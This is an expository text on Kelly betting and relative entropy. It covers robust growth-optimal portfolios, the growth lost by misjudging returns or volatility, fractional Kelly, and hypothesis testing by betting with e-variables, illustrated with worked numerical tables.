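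Suppose two horses race at even money, and horse a's chance of winning is either 0.5 or 0.8. Believing a higher chance increases the loss if the truth is 0.5 and reduces it if the truth is 0.8. The best compromise makes the two losses equal:

D(0.5||q) = D(0.8||q).

Writing out both sides gives 0.3 log₂( q/(1 − q) ) = 0.278, so q is about 0.655. The loss is then 0.073 bits per race, whichever chance is true. The table compares this belief with the alternatives, in bits per race.

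| Believed chance that a wins | Growth if the chance is 0.5 | Growth if the chance is 0.8 | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.278 |
| 0.655 | −0.073 | 0.205 | 0.073 |
| 0.8 | −0.322 | 0.278 | 0.322 |

If the true chance stays the same from race to race, the gambler can soon do better by learning than by keeping to the compromise of 0.655. He can put half his money into a strategy that bets as if the chance were 0.5 and half into one that bets as if it were 0.8, and move no money between them. One of the two uses the true chance, so he never falls behind the well-informed gambler by more than one bit in total. A gambler who keeps to 0.655 has lost more than that, on average, after 14 races. The fixed compromise is more useful for a short series of bets, or when the chance may switch unpredictably between the two values.

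*Distributional Robust Kelly Gambling* (Boyd, 2018) instead has the gambler choose the bet with the highest worst-case growth rate, without comparing it with what a better-informed gambler would have earned. In this example he stakes half on each horse, because any other stake shrinks his wealth if the true chance is 0.5. He is sure not to lose money, but gives up 0.278 bits per race if the chance is 0.8. At fair odds, this criterion leads him to act on whichever distribution is closest to the bookmaker's, among the candidates and their mixtures. For someone who mainly fears losing money, it is a better fit than minimizing the worst-case loss of growth, which also takes missed opportunities into account.

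Boyd shows that finding the robust bet is a convex problem, though a computer can't always solve it quickly. *On Solving Robust Log-Optimal Portfolio* (2022) applies the criterion to stocks and treats percentage trading costs as a reduction in returns. Lillo, Mazzarisi and Tsaknaki (2025) instead change what the investor can buy. In *Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options*, they use a simple model where a stock either rises or falls to show that adding an option on the stock allows growth-optimal portfolios that are robust to estimation errors.

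### Robust portfolios on real prices

In *Robust Growth-Optimal Portfolios*, Rujeerapaiboon, Kuhn and Wiesemann assume that the investor knows only the means, variances and correlations of returns. The investor picks a time horizon and an acceptable chance of failure, such as 5 per cent. He then looks for the fixed proportions that guarantee the highest growth over that horizon, with at most that chance of failure, under every distribution consistent with what he knows. To make the problem solvable, they replace the logarithm with a quadratic approximation. The resulting portfolios resemble fractional Kelly strategies, with the fraction determined by the horizon and the chance of failure.

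They tested several strategies on historical prices, with a trading cost of half a per cent. The strategies that needed estimates based them on the previous ten years of monthly returns and updated them every year. The table shows the factor by which each strategy multiplied the starting money.

| Strategy | Ten industries, 2000–2012 | iShares funds, 2006–2013 | Dow Jones shares, 2000–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
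| Log-optimal for the estimates | 0.87 | 1.10 | 0.38 |
| Half Kelly | 1.04 | 1.11 | 0.41 |
| Robust | 2.36 | 1.15 | 1.96 |
| Robust, allowing for errors in the estimates | 2.45 | 1.16 | 2.21 |
| Universal portfolio | 1.88 | 1.05 | 2.42 |
| Equal shares | 1.87 | 1.05 | 2.40 |

The log-optimal strategy lost money in two of the three tests. Rujeerapaiboon and colleagues explain that it invests heavily in assets with high estimated average returns, and those estimates are often too high. In the industry test, it fell at one point to 67 per cent below its earlier peak, while the robust portfolio never fell more than 36 per cent. Half Kelly did little better, because halving the stakes doesn't correct a poor choice of assets.

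The universal portfolio did almost exactly as well as the equal-shares portfolio, which suggests that it learned very little from 13 years of monthly data. With the Dow Jones stocks, both finished ahead of the robust portfolios, although the equal-shares portfolio uses no estimates.

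## Continuous trading with a misjudged return

Portfolios built from past prices often do badly because average returns are hard to estimate. The loss from misjudging them has a simple formula in a standard model of share prices with continuous trading.

The model is geometric Brownian motion. The price moves without jumps, and its percentage changes in separate periods are independent. Over a short time h, measured in years, the stock returns

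(r + μ)h + σ√h ε,

where ε is a fresh draw from the standard normal distribution. Here r is the interest rate on cash, and μ is the excess return, the stock's average return above that rate. The volatility σ measures how widely the return varies over a year. The ratio θ = μ/σ is the market price of risk, or the excess return per unit of volatility. In the example used from here on, the excess return is 5 per cent and the volatility 20 per cent, so θ is 0.25. All growth rates are in nats per year.

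### The growth rate of a constant portfolio

Suppose an investor keeps a share b of his wealth in the stock and the rest in cash. He borrows if b is above 1 and sells the stock short if b is negative. Over a short time h, his wealth grows by the fraction

z = rh + b(μh + σ√h ε).

For small z, ln(1 + z) is close to z − z²/2. The average of z is rh + bμh, and the average of z² is b²σ²h plus terms in h² that become negligible. Dividing by h gives

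growth rate = r + bμ − ½b²σ².

If the investor doubles his holding, he doubles his excess return but quadruples the growth he loses to volatility. The best share is μ/σ², which gives an excess growth rate (growth above the interest rate) of ½θ². In the example, the best share is 1.25, so the investor borrows 25 coins for every 100 he owns, and his excess growth rate is 0.031.

Any other share b would be best if the price of risk were bσ, which is also the volatility of the investor's wealth. Subtracting his growth rate from the best one and completing the square gives

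growth loss = ½(θ − bσ)².

The loss is therefore half the squared gap between the true price of risk and the price his portfolio implies. The table applies this to investors who know the volatility but disagree about the excess return.

| Believed excess return | Share in the stock | Volatility of wealth | Excess growth | Growth loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.031 |
| 2 per cent | 0.5 | 10 per cent | 0.020 | 0.011 |
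| 5 per cent (true) | 1.25 | 25 per cent | 0.031 | 0 |
| 8 per cent | 2 | 40 per cent | 0.020 | 0.011 |
| 10 per cent | 2.5 | 50 per cent | 0 | 0.031 |
| 15 per cent | 3.75 | 75 per cent | −0.094 | 0.125 |

An investor who believes the return is 10 per cent holds twice the amount that maximises growth, and their wealth grows no faster than if they held only cash. Unlike in a horse race, overestimating the return reduces growth no more than underestimating it by the same amount. But although an investor who believes 8 per cent gets the same growth as one who believes 2 per cent, their volatility is four times as high.

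### A loss equal to the relative entropy

In *Objective and subjective entropy measures of portfolio suboptimality*, Sharma proves that this loss equals the relative entropy exactly if the investor can borrow and sell short freely and is right about the volatility. The proof uses a change of measure, which keeps the same possible price paths but gives them different probabilities. For a constant portfolio, it works as follows:

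1. Find the belief Q that would make the investor's portfolio the best one. It has the true volatility, but its price of risk is θ′ = bσ.
2. Compare the probabilities of one small price move under P and Q. Suppose the move contains a random shock w = √h ε on top of the true average return. Someone who believes Q expects a different average, so he sees the shock as w + (θ − θ′)h. In both cases, shocks follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance h. The logarithm of p/q for this move is therefore (θ − θ′)w + ½(θ − θ′)²h.
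3. Add these logarithms over T years. If W is the sum of the shocks, the total is (θ − θ′)W + ½(θ − θ′)²T.
4. Average under P. The shocks average zero, which leaves D(P||Q) = ½(θ − θ′)²T.

This is the growth loss over T years. The bound is exact because the total in step 3 is also the logarithm of the ratio of the better-informed investor's wealth to the mistaken investor's. The wealth ratio therefore equals p/q on every price path, just as it does for every possible winner in a horse race, and this is the condition for equality in Barron and Cover's theorem.

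This works only if the investor trades continuously. The price in this model can move by any amount between two trades, so an investor who borrows and then waits could lose everything. Bäuerle, Urban and Veraart (2010), in *The Relaxed Investor with Partial Information*, show that someone who trades only at fixed intervals should never borrow or sell short, however brief the intervals. In the example, such an investor puts all his wealth in the stock whether he believes the return is 5 per cent or 8 per cent, so the mistake doesn't reduce his growth, although the relative entropy is still 0.011 a year.

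### How the wrong portfolio looks to its owner

Sharma also calculates the difference in growth that someone who believes Q would expect. If Q were true, the mistaken investor's portfolio would be the best one and would outgrow the better-informed investor's by D(Q||P), which equals D(P||Q) when both prices of risk are constant. The investor who believes the return is 8 per cent therefore expects to outgrow the better-informed investor by 0.011 a year, but he falls behind at that rate.

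The two relative entropies can differ if the error depends on the price. Suppose an investor is right about the excess return when the stock is below its starting price, but believes the excess return is 8 per cent when the stock is above it. He expects the stock to spend more time above that price than it really will, so his imagined advantage is larger than his actual loss.

An investor's results are slow to show that such a belief is wrong. After 16 years, the investor who always believes the return is 8 per cent still has about a 38 per cent chance of being richer than the better-informed investor, and after a century his chance is about 23 per cent.

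### The cost of estimating the return

Nobody tells a real investor the excess return. Suppose he estimates it from the stock's average over the past T years. The typical error is σ/√T, which for 16 years of data is 5 percentage points, as large as the excess return itself. Dividing by σ gives a typical error of 1/√T in the price of risk. The squared error averages 1/T, so

average growth loss = 1/(2T).

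The average loss doesn't depend on the stock's volatility. A more volatile stock's return is harder to estimate, but the investor also holds less of the stock. With 16 years of data, the loss averages 0.031 a year, which is as large as the whole gain from holding the stock. Reducing the loss to a tenth of the gain takes 160 years of data. If the investor chooses among several stocks, each additional stock adds 1/(2T) to the average yearly loss, where T is the number of years of data.

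The estimates also make his portfolio look better than it is. Over the 16 years used to choose it, the portfolio would have had an average excess growth of 0.0625, twice the best possible rate, but its average afterwards is zero. Frahm (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Estimators for the Log-Optimal Portfolio*, proves that when borrowing and short sales are ruled out, an estimated portfolio on average does worse on new data than the truly log-optimal one, but looks better on the data used to choose it than the log-optimal portfolio really is.

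Checking prices more often doesn't improve an investor's estimate of the return. The average growth of a price over 16 years depends only on its first and last values, so the daily prices in between don't affect it. Bäuerle and colleagues find that an investor who sees prices only at intervals has, at those times, the same estimate of the return as one who watches continuously.

The loss has also been calculated for an investor who learns as he trades. The interest rate is about 3 per cent and the stock's volatility is 30 per cent. The stock's average return is unknown, and its distribution has a mean of about 5 per cent and a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. Over one year, an investor who knows the return gains 0.122 nats on average, while one who infers it from prices as well as possible gains 0.039. Cash alone would give 0.030, so the investor who has to learn the return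 misses about nine tenths of the growth the stock could add.

In one of Frahm's simulations, two shares have the same expected return of 10 per cent a year, the same volatility of 20 per cent and a correlation of 0.3. The best portfolio is split equally between them. Frahm generated 100 samples of 250 daily returns and estimated the best portfolio from each. Of these portfolios, 91 held only one of the two shares. Ten times as much data helped little. When Frahm supplied the true expected returns and estimated only the other parameters, none of the portfolios held only one share.

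Frahm concludes that estimating the log-optimal portfolio is futile for an investor who can't predict returns. This is true of the portfolio's composition, but in this example holding one share instead of both reduces growth by only 0.007 nats a year, because the investor can't borrow to act on his errors. If he could borrow and sell short without limit, estimating the portfolio from one year of data on two shares would reduce his growth by an average of about 1 nat a year.

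### Betting a fraction of Kelly

An investor who doesn't trust his estimate can hold less than it recommends. Brockwell (2021), in *Fractional Growth Portfolio Investment*, describes fractional-Kelly portfolios, which put a fraction f of wealth in the growth-optimal portfolio and the rest in cash. If the investor knows the true price of risk, his excess growth is

(2f − f²) × ½θ².

Half Kelly therefore gives three quarters of the best excess growth with half the volatility. When the investor has to estimate the price of risk, the average becomes

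fθ² − ½f²(θ² + 1/T),

which is largest at

f = θ²/(θ² + 1/T).

The table shows the average excess growth in the example.

| Years of data | Full Kelly | Half Kelly | Best fraction | Growth with the best fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.094 | −0.008 | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.016 | 0.50 | 0.016 |
| 50 | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.76 | 0.024 |
| 100 | 0.026 | 0.022 | 0.86 | 0.027 |

With 16 years of data, full Kelly gains nothing on average, while half Kelly keeps half of the best possible gain. Full Kelly does better than half Kelly only with more than 48 years of data.

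The formula is hard to use because the best fraction depends on the price of risk, which the investor is trying to estimate. *The Axiomatic Trader* (Li, 2026) replaces θ² with s², a measure of how large the price of risk typically is among the strategies the investor might consider. If τ² is the variance of the estimation error, the best fraction is s²/(s² + τ²). An investor who thinks most strategies are worth little should therefore bet a small fraction on any that looks good.

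Betting this fraction is equivalent to moving the estimate towards zero and then betting full Kelly. Half Kelly here means acting on a belief halfway between the investor's estimate and an excess return of zero, just as in a horse race it means acting on a belief halfway between the gambler's and the bookmaker's. An investor whose forecasting method already makes this correction shouldn't make it again. *Portfolio choice and the Bayesian Kelly criterion* (Browne and Whitt, 1996) also derives optimal policies for investors who can't observe the parameters. Bäuerle and colleagues show that an investor who can borrow and trade continuously should bet full Kelly on his average estimate given everything he has seen.

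Li presents half Kelly as an upper limit for a researcher whose model is as complex as her data can support. Li adds that averaging many fits of the same model to slightly different samples can reduce the error and so justify a larger fraction.

Another reason many investors bet less than full Kelly is that they dislike its risk. *Optimal Betting* (2025) treats the fraction of full Kelly that an investor bets as a measure of risk aversion. In this model, someone whose utility is −1/x, where x is wealth, should bet exactly half Kelly even if he knows the excess return. If estimation error and dislike of risk would each justify half Kelly on their own, he should bet about a quarter.

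### Misjudged volatility

Suppose an investor is right about the excess return but believes the volatility is 30 per cent. He puts 0.05/0.09, or 56 per cent, of his wealth in the stock instead of 125 per cent. His portfolio implies a price of risk of 0.111, so his loss is ½(0.25 − 0.111)², or about 0.010 a year. The relative entropy of the true distribution from his belief is infinite, so the bound puts no finite limit on his loss.

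The relative entropy is infinite because someone who watches the price continuously can tell the two volatilities apart with certainty. They can divide a day into short intervals and add up the squared changes in the logarithm of the price. As the intervals get shorter, the random variations average out and the sum approaches σ² times the length of the day in years. With 250 trading days a year, this limit is 0.00016 if the volatility is 20 per cent and 0.00036 if it is 30 per cent. Each model gives probability one to its own limit and zero to the other, so absolute continuity fails.

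An error about the volatility is very different from an error about the return, which affects the price only gradually. The 390 one-minute price changes in a trading day would be enough to estimate the volatility to within about 0.7 percentage points, whereas 16 years of prices leave a typical error of 5 points in the estimated excess return. *Multidimensional specific relative entropy between continuous martingales* (2024) gives a minimal example in which the relative entropy is infinite, comparing a Brownian motion with the same motion when every movement is doubled.

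The relative entropy is finite if the observer sees prices only at intervals, but it grows with the number of prices he sees. Each observation adds about 0.128 nats, however short the interval, so the relative entropy is about 1.5 nats a year for monthly prices and 32 for daily ones. The growth loss is about 0.01 in both cases.

The relative entropy divided by the number of observations can approach a finite limit as the number of observations grows. This limit is called the specific relative entropy, and *On the specific relative entropy between martingale diffusions on the line* (2022) gives an explicit formula for a class of random processes. Here it is 0.128 nats per observation. It measures how easily an observer can tell the volatilities apart, but it doesn't measure lost growth. An investor who knew the excess return was zero would hold no stock and lose no growth, whatever he believed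 about the volatility.

Sharma's identity still gives the loss if the truth is compared with a belief that has the true volatility and would make the investor's portfolio optimal. A share of 56 per cent would be optimal for someone who knows the volatility is 20 per cent and believes the excess return is 2.2 per cent. The relative entropy of the truth from that belief is 0.010 nats a year, which is exactly the growth the investor loses.

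Underestimating volatility is more dangerous. An investor who believes it is about 14 per cent holds twice the best amount of stock, and his wealth grows no faster than cash. One who believes it is 10 per cent holds four times the best amount, and his wealth grows 0.25 nats a year more slowly than cash.

However, an investor who sees prices frequently can quickly correct such errors. Bäuerle and colleagues simulated investors who knew the average return but had to estimate the volatility, and who could not borrow or sell short. In the case with the most uncertain volatility, not knowing it reduced the expected logarithm of wealth after a year by 0.006 for investors who saw four prices and by less than 0.0004 for those who saw 200.

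## Testing a hypothesis by betting against it

If a gambler grows rich at a bookmaker's odds, there is reason to doubt the bookmaker's probabilities. Some statisticians test hypotheses this way. A tester bets against a hypothesis at odds calculated from it, and her winnings measure the evidence against it. Relative entropy limits how much growth in wealth, and therefore in evidence, she loses by betting on the wrong alternative.

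### Winnings as evidence

*The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (Shafer, 2019) sets out the rules. Before seeing the outcome, the tester chooses any payoff that can't be negative and pays what it would be worth on average if the hypothesis were true. If the hypothesis is that a coin is fair, for example, she can pay one dollar for a bet that returns $1.20 on heads and $0.80 on tails, because those payoffs would average one dollar. If a series of such bets turns her dollar into $100, either the coin isn't fair or she has been very lucky. Shafer suggests that multiplying the money by 5 might merit attention, and that multiplying it by 100 or 1,000 might settle the matter.

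An ordinary significance test at the 5 per cent level is also a bet of this kind. The tester picks a set of outcomes that has a 5 per cent chance under the hypothesis, and receives 20 dollars for each dollar staked if the outcome falls in the set and nothing otherwise. If she repeats such a bet with all her money, she will soon have none. With less extreme bets, she or another team can stake the winnings on the next experiment, and the factors by which each bet changes the money multiply. Failed bets also have to be counted. A scientist who stakes a dollar on each of 20 chemicals and wins 20 dollars on only the last one has just broken even.

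Statisticians call the payoff of a one-dollar bet an e-variable. A payoff T is an e-variable for a hypothesis R if it is never negative and

E_R(T) ≤ 1.

If R is true, T therefore reaches 20 with probability at most 1/20. Ville's inequality extends this to a series of bets, giving the tester's wealth at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. So she can check her wealth after every flip and stop whenever she likes. Classical tests with a fixed sample size lose their guarantees if she does this, as Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026) point out in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*.

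A tester who is free to stop at any time needs stronger evidence to reject a hypothesis. An ordinary test with 100 flips, looking only for too many heads, rejects the hypothesis that the coin is fair at the 5 per cent level if there are at least 59 heads. A tester who bets on every flip, so that each dollar becomes $1.20 on heads and $0.80 on tails, needs at least 63 heads to finish with 20 times her starting money, although she may have reached that amount earlier and could have stopped then.

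She also can't choose her bet in hindsight. Polson and colleagues imagine two accounts, one that bets everything on heads and one that bets everything on tails. After one flip, one account has always doubled, even if the coin is fair, so the richer account's balance isn't evidence that the coin is biased. The average of the two balances is still a valid measure of evidence.

The hypothesis can also be a forecaster who announces new probabilities every day. Vovk (2018), in *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability*, uses the capital of a sceptic who bets against the forecaster to measure how far the forecasts have been discredited. Suppose two forecasters keep disagreeing by enough, and the second never rules out anything that the first thinks possible. Then two sceptics, one betting against each forecaster, can coordinate so that at least one of them becomes infinitely rich.

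### The cost of a wrong alternative

Every bet against a hypothesis favours some other distribution. Suppose a payoff T has an expected value of exactly 1 under R. The numbers q(x) = r(x)T(x) are then non-negative and add up to 1, so they form a distribution Q, which Shafer calls the implied alternative. The payoff is

T(x) = q(x)/r(x).

The payoffs of $1.20 and $0.80 imply that heads has a chance of 0.6. If outcomes really follow P, the evidence grows at the rate

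Σ p(x) log( q(x)/r(x) ) = D(P||R) − D(P||Q).

This is the bookmaker decomposition from the horse race, with the hypothesis's probabilities in place of the bookmaker's. Evidence against the hypothesis grows fastest when the tester bets according to the true distribution P. Betting according to a different distribution Q reduces the growth rate by exactly D(P||Q).

The number of flips she needs for a 20-fold win is roughly the logarithm of 20 divided by the growth rate. The table shows this calculation for a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6, tested against the hypothesis that it is fair.

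| Assumed chance of heads | Growth rate in bits per flip | Flips for a 20-fold win |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.0217 | 199 |
| 0.60 (true) | 0.0290 | 149 |
| 0.65 | 0.0213 | 203 |
| 0.69 | 0.0029 | 1,471 |
| 0.80 | −0.122 | none: wealth shrinks |

The number of flips a test takes varies widely. Polson and colleagues simulated 200,000 tests of a coin with a 0.65 chance of heads, in which the tester bet on the right alternative. The formula gives 65.6 flips for a 20-fold win. The simulated average was 68.2, slightly higher because the last bet usually takes the wealth past the target. The standard deviation was 53.2 flips. For the coin in the table, their formula for the standard deviation gives about 120 flips when the tester bets on the right alternative.

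The tester who assumes 0.8 loses money, like the gambler who believed 0.8 in the even-money race, because her distribution is further from the truth than the one that sets the odds. Her losses are evidence against her own alternative, but they don't show that the coin is fair, since that hypothesis is also false.

This tester has a chance of between 26 and 32 per cent of reaching 20 times her money through a lucky early run, before the decline sets in. Her chance of ever reaching a million times her money is only about half a per cent. Polson and colleagues write that detection becomes impossible in such a case, whatever the threshold, which is too strong for a modest threshold.

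She can protect herself in several ways. If she holds back half her money from every bet, her implied alternative moves from 0.8 to 0.65, and she can expect a 20-fold win after about 203 flips. If she can't decide between 0.6 and 0.8, she can split her money equally between an account for each. She loses at most one bit this way, which takes about 34 extra flips to make up. If she has no alternative in mind, she can estimate the chance of heads as she goes, using the Krichevsky-Trofimov rule. With 60 per cent heads, she then needs about 300 flips.

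### Hypotheses that allow many distributions

Many hypotheses, such as "heads comes up at most half the time", allow more than one distribution. An e-variable for such a hypothesis must have an expected value of at most 1 under every distribution it allows. The bet that pays $1.20 on heads and $0.80 on tails is still an e-variable here. If heads has probability r, the bet's expected value is 0.8 + 0.4r, which is at most 1 whenever r is at most one half.

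A tester who believes in an alternative Q wants the e-variable with the highest expected logarithm under Q. Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf (2024), in *The numeraire e-variable and reverse information projection*, call it the numeraire, after a similar portfolio in finance. They define it as an e-variable T_Q that is positive with probability one under Q and satisfies

E_Q( T/T_Q ) ≤ 1 for every e-variable T.

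The expected ratio of any rival payoff to the numeraire is therefore at most 1. Larsson and colleagues prove that a numeraire exists for every pair of hypothesis and alternative, and that any two versions of it agree with probability one under Q. When the hypothesis is a single distribution R that gives positive probability to everything possible under Q, the numeraire is q/r. They also show that if the numeraire for one hypothesis is still an e-variable for a larger one, it is the numeraire for the larger one too. The bet at $1.20 and $0.80 is therefore also the best one against "at most half", and the extra distributions in that hypothesis don't slow the growth of evidence against it.

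The numeraire property is equivalent to log-optimality. We can prove this by moving a small part of the stake into a rival payoff, just as the investor moved a little wealth into a rival portfolio. This works because any mixture of two e-variables is an e-variable. Ramdas (2026), in *Competitive optimality in testing by betting via Bell-Cover randomization*, traces the argument to Bell and Cover, who proved the equivalence in 1988 for any family of payoffs that contains all its mixtures.

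Ramdas adds another equivalent property, based on the fair lottery of the investor who only wants to be ahead after one period. A tester who enters this lottery and then uses the numeraire has at least an even chance of finishing ahead of any rival who can't see the result of her draw, and no other e-variable gives her this guarantee against every rival. Entering the lottery is a poor way to gather evidence, however, because she loses 0.44 bits on average and is less likely to reject a false hypothesis.

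### The same bound for tests

Suppose outcomes follow P but the tester believes Q. Let T_P and T_Q be the numeraires for the two distributions, against the same hypothesis. Assume that D(P||Q) is finite and that Q rules out everything the whole hypothesis rules out. (Otherwise the tester could promise herself an infinite payoff on an event that is impossible under the hypothesis.) The portfolio proof then carries over, with T_P and T_Q in place of the two wealth factors. Only the justification of its last step changes. That step needs

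E_Q( T_P/T_Q ) ≤ 1,

which now follows from the numeraire property instead of the Kuhn-Tucker conditions, because T_P is one of the rivals of T_Q. The tester therefore never loses more than D(P||Q) per observation, however many distributions the hypothesis allows.

For a hypothesis with a single distribution, T_P/T_Q equals p/q and the loss equals the bound. With more distributions, the loss can be smaller. Suppose each observation records a coin flip and whether it rained, and the hypothesis is that the chance of heads is 0.5 whatever the weather. The tester correctly believes that the chance of heads is 0.6 and that the weather doesn't affect the coin. But she thinks it rains on 90% of days, when it actually rains on 50%. The relative entropy is 0.737 bits, yet she loses nothing, because the best bet against this hypothesis ignores the weather.

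### An investor's wealth as evidence

An investor can unintentionally test the hypothesis that no asset has a positive expected gain. If the hypothesis is true, every portfolio without borrowing or short sales has an expected wealth factor of at most 1, so the wealth factor is an e-variable. A large increase in the investor's wealth is therefore evidence that some asset is profitable on average.

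Móri's theorem, which Barron and Cover cite, gives the best rate at which this evidence can grow. The market's best growth rate equals the smallest relative entropy of P from any distribution that satisfies the hypothesis. Larsson and colleagues prove a general version for e-variables, replacing the hypothesis with the "effective null", which contains every distribution under which no e-variable is expected to gain. The numeraire's expected logarithm equals the smallest relative entropy of the truth from anything in this larger set.

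Móri's equality can fail if the best portfolio holds no cash, as in the two-horse race without a pocket. It also fails for an investor who can't borrow and puts all his money in the stock that doubles or halves, when a doubling has probability 0.8. His wealth grows at 0.6 bits per period, but the smallest relative entropy is 0.663 bits. A tester could achieve the higher rate with an e-variable that pays 2.4 after a doubling and 0.3 after a halving, but the investor would have to borrow to match those payoffs.

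The equality holds in every market if G, the distribution in Móri's theorem, can be any list of non-negative numbers g(x) for which Σ g(x)X_i(x) ≤ 1 for each asset i, whether or not the numbers sum to 1. The best list is p(x) divided by the best wealth factor. The Kuhn-Tucker conditions show that it qualifies, and Jensen's inequality shows that no other list gives a smaller value. In the example, the numbers are 0.8/2 and 0.2/0.5, which both equal 0.4, and the formula for relative entropy then gives exactly 0.6 bits. Larsson and colleagues likewise let the members of the effective null have a total probability below 1.

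Vecer (2026), in *Numeraire Invariance of Entropy-Projected Martingale Measures*, proves the equality for a market with cash, finitely many outcomes and unlimited borrowing and short sales. Because the investor can bet on a rise or a fall, G must now give every asset an expected gain of exactly zero. Any portfolio with a positive wealth factor S then has an expected value of 1 under G. The numbers g(x)S(x) therefore form a distribution, which Vecer writes as SG, and

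D(P||G) − E_P log S = D(P||SG).

So each G sets an upper limit on growth, and a portfolio falls short of that limit by a relative entropy. For the investor who put 80 per cent of his wealth in the stock that doubles or halves with equal chances, SG gives a doubling a probability of 0.6, the belief for which his portfolio is best. His growth loss is D(P||SG), or 0.0294 bits.

Vecer also shows that the closest G gives new contracts the same prices whichever currency or asset the investor uses as the unit of account. Minimising D(G||P) instead can produce conflicting prices for contracts that the existing assets can't reproduce.

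### The fastest possible growth of evidence

For repeated observations, a natural guess is that evidence against a hypothesis can grow at the smallest relative entropy of P from any distribution the hypothesis allows. Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *The optimal betting wealth growth rate*, prove that this guess is sometimes too high. The best rate, for independent observations that share one distribution, is

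lim (1/n) min D(P^n||G),

where P^n is the true distribution of n observations and G ranges over the effective null for sequences of that length. The rate equals the guess if the hypothesis allows only finitely many distributions, and under a more general continuity condition.

One of their examples is a fair coin tested against the hypothesis that the chance of heads is either 1/4 or 3/4. The guessed growth rate is 0.208 bits per flip. But a fair coin is the average of the two coins in the hypothesis, so the tester can't expect to gain by betting on single flips and has to bet on several together. She can bet that two flips will differ, getting back 4/3 of her stake if they do and 4/5 if they don't, which is fair under both chances. This gains only 0.023 bits per flip on average. If she stakes all her money on each of 50 pairs and half of them differ, she ends with about five times what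 she started with.

She does much better with longer blocks. Suppose she fixes a block of 100 flips in advance. Her payoff is the probability of the whole sequence for a fair coin, divided by the average of its probabilities under the two chances in the hypothesis. With 50 heads, her money multiplies by about 1.8 million, and with 55 by about 14,500. As the blocks get longer, her growth rate approaches 0.208 bits per flip.

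If the hypothesis contains infinitely many distributions, even long blocks may not help. Ram and Ramdas consider numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Their hypothesis contains a sequence of distributions that nearly match the true one, except that each makes a short interval next to 0 almost impossible. The intervals get shorter along the sequence, but the probabilities inside them shrink so fast that the relative entropy always stays above half a nat. Yet for any fixed number of observations, some distribution in the hypothesis is almost indistinguishable from the true one, because all the observations will probably fall outside its interval. The best growth rate is therefore zero.

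Ram and Ramdas also prove that if the rate is positive, then for any limit a tester sets on the risk of rejecting a true hypothesis, some test keeps to that limit and is certain to reject the hypothesis eventually when outcomes follow P. They prove that if the rate is zero, there is at least one limit for which no test does both.
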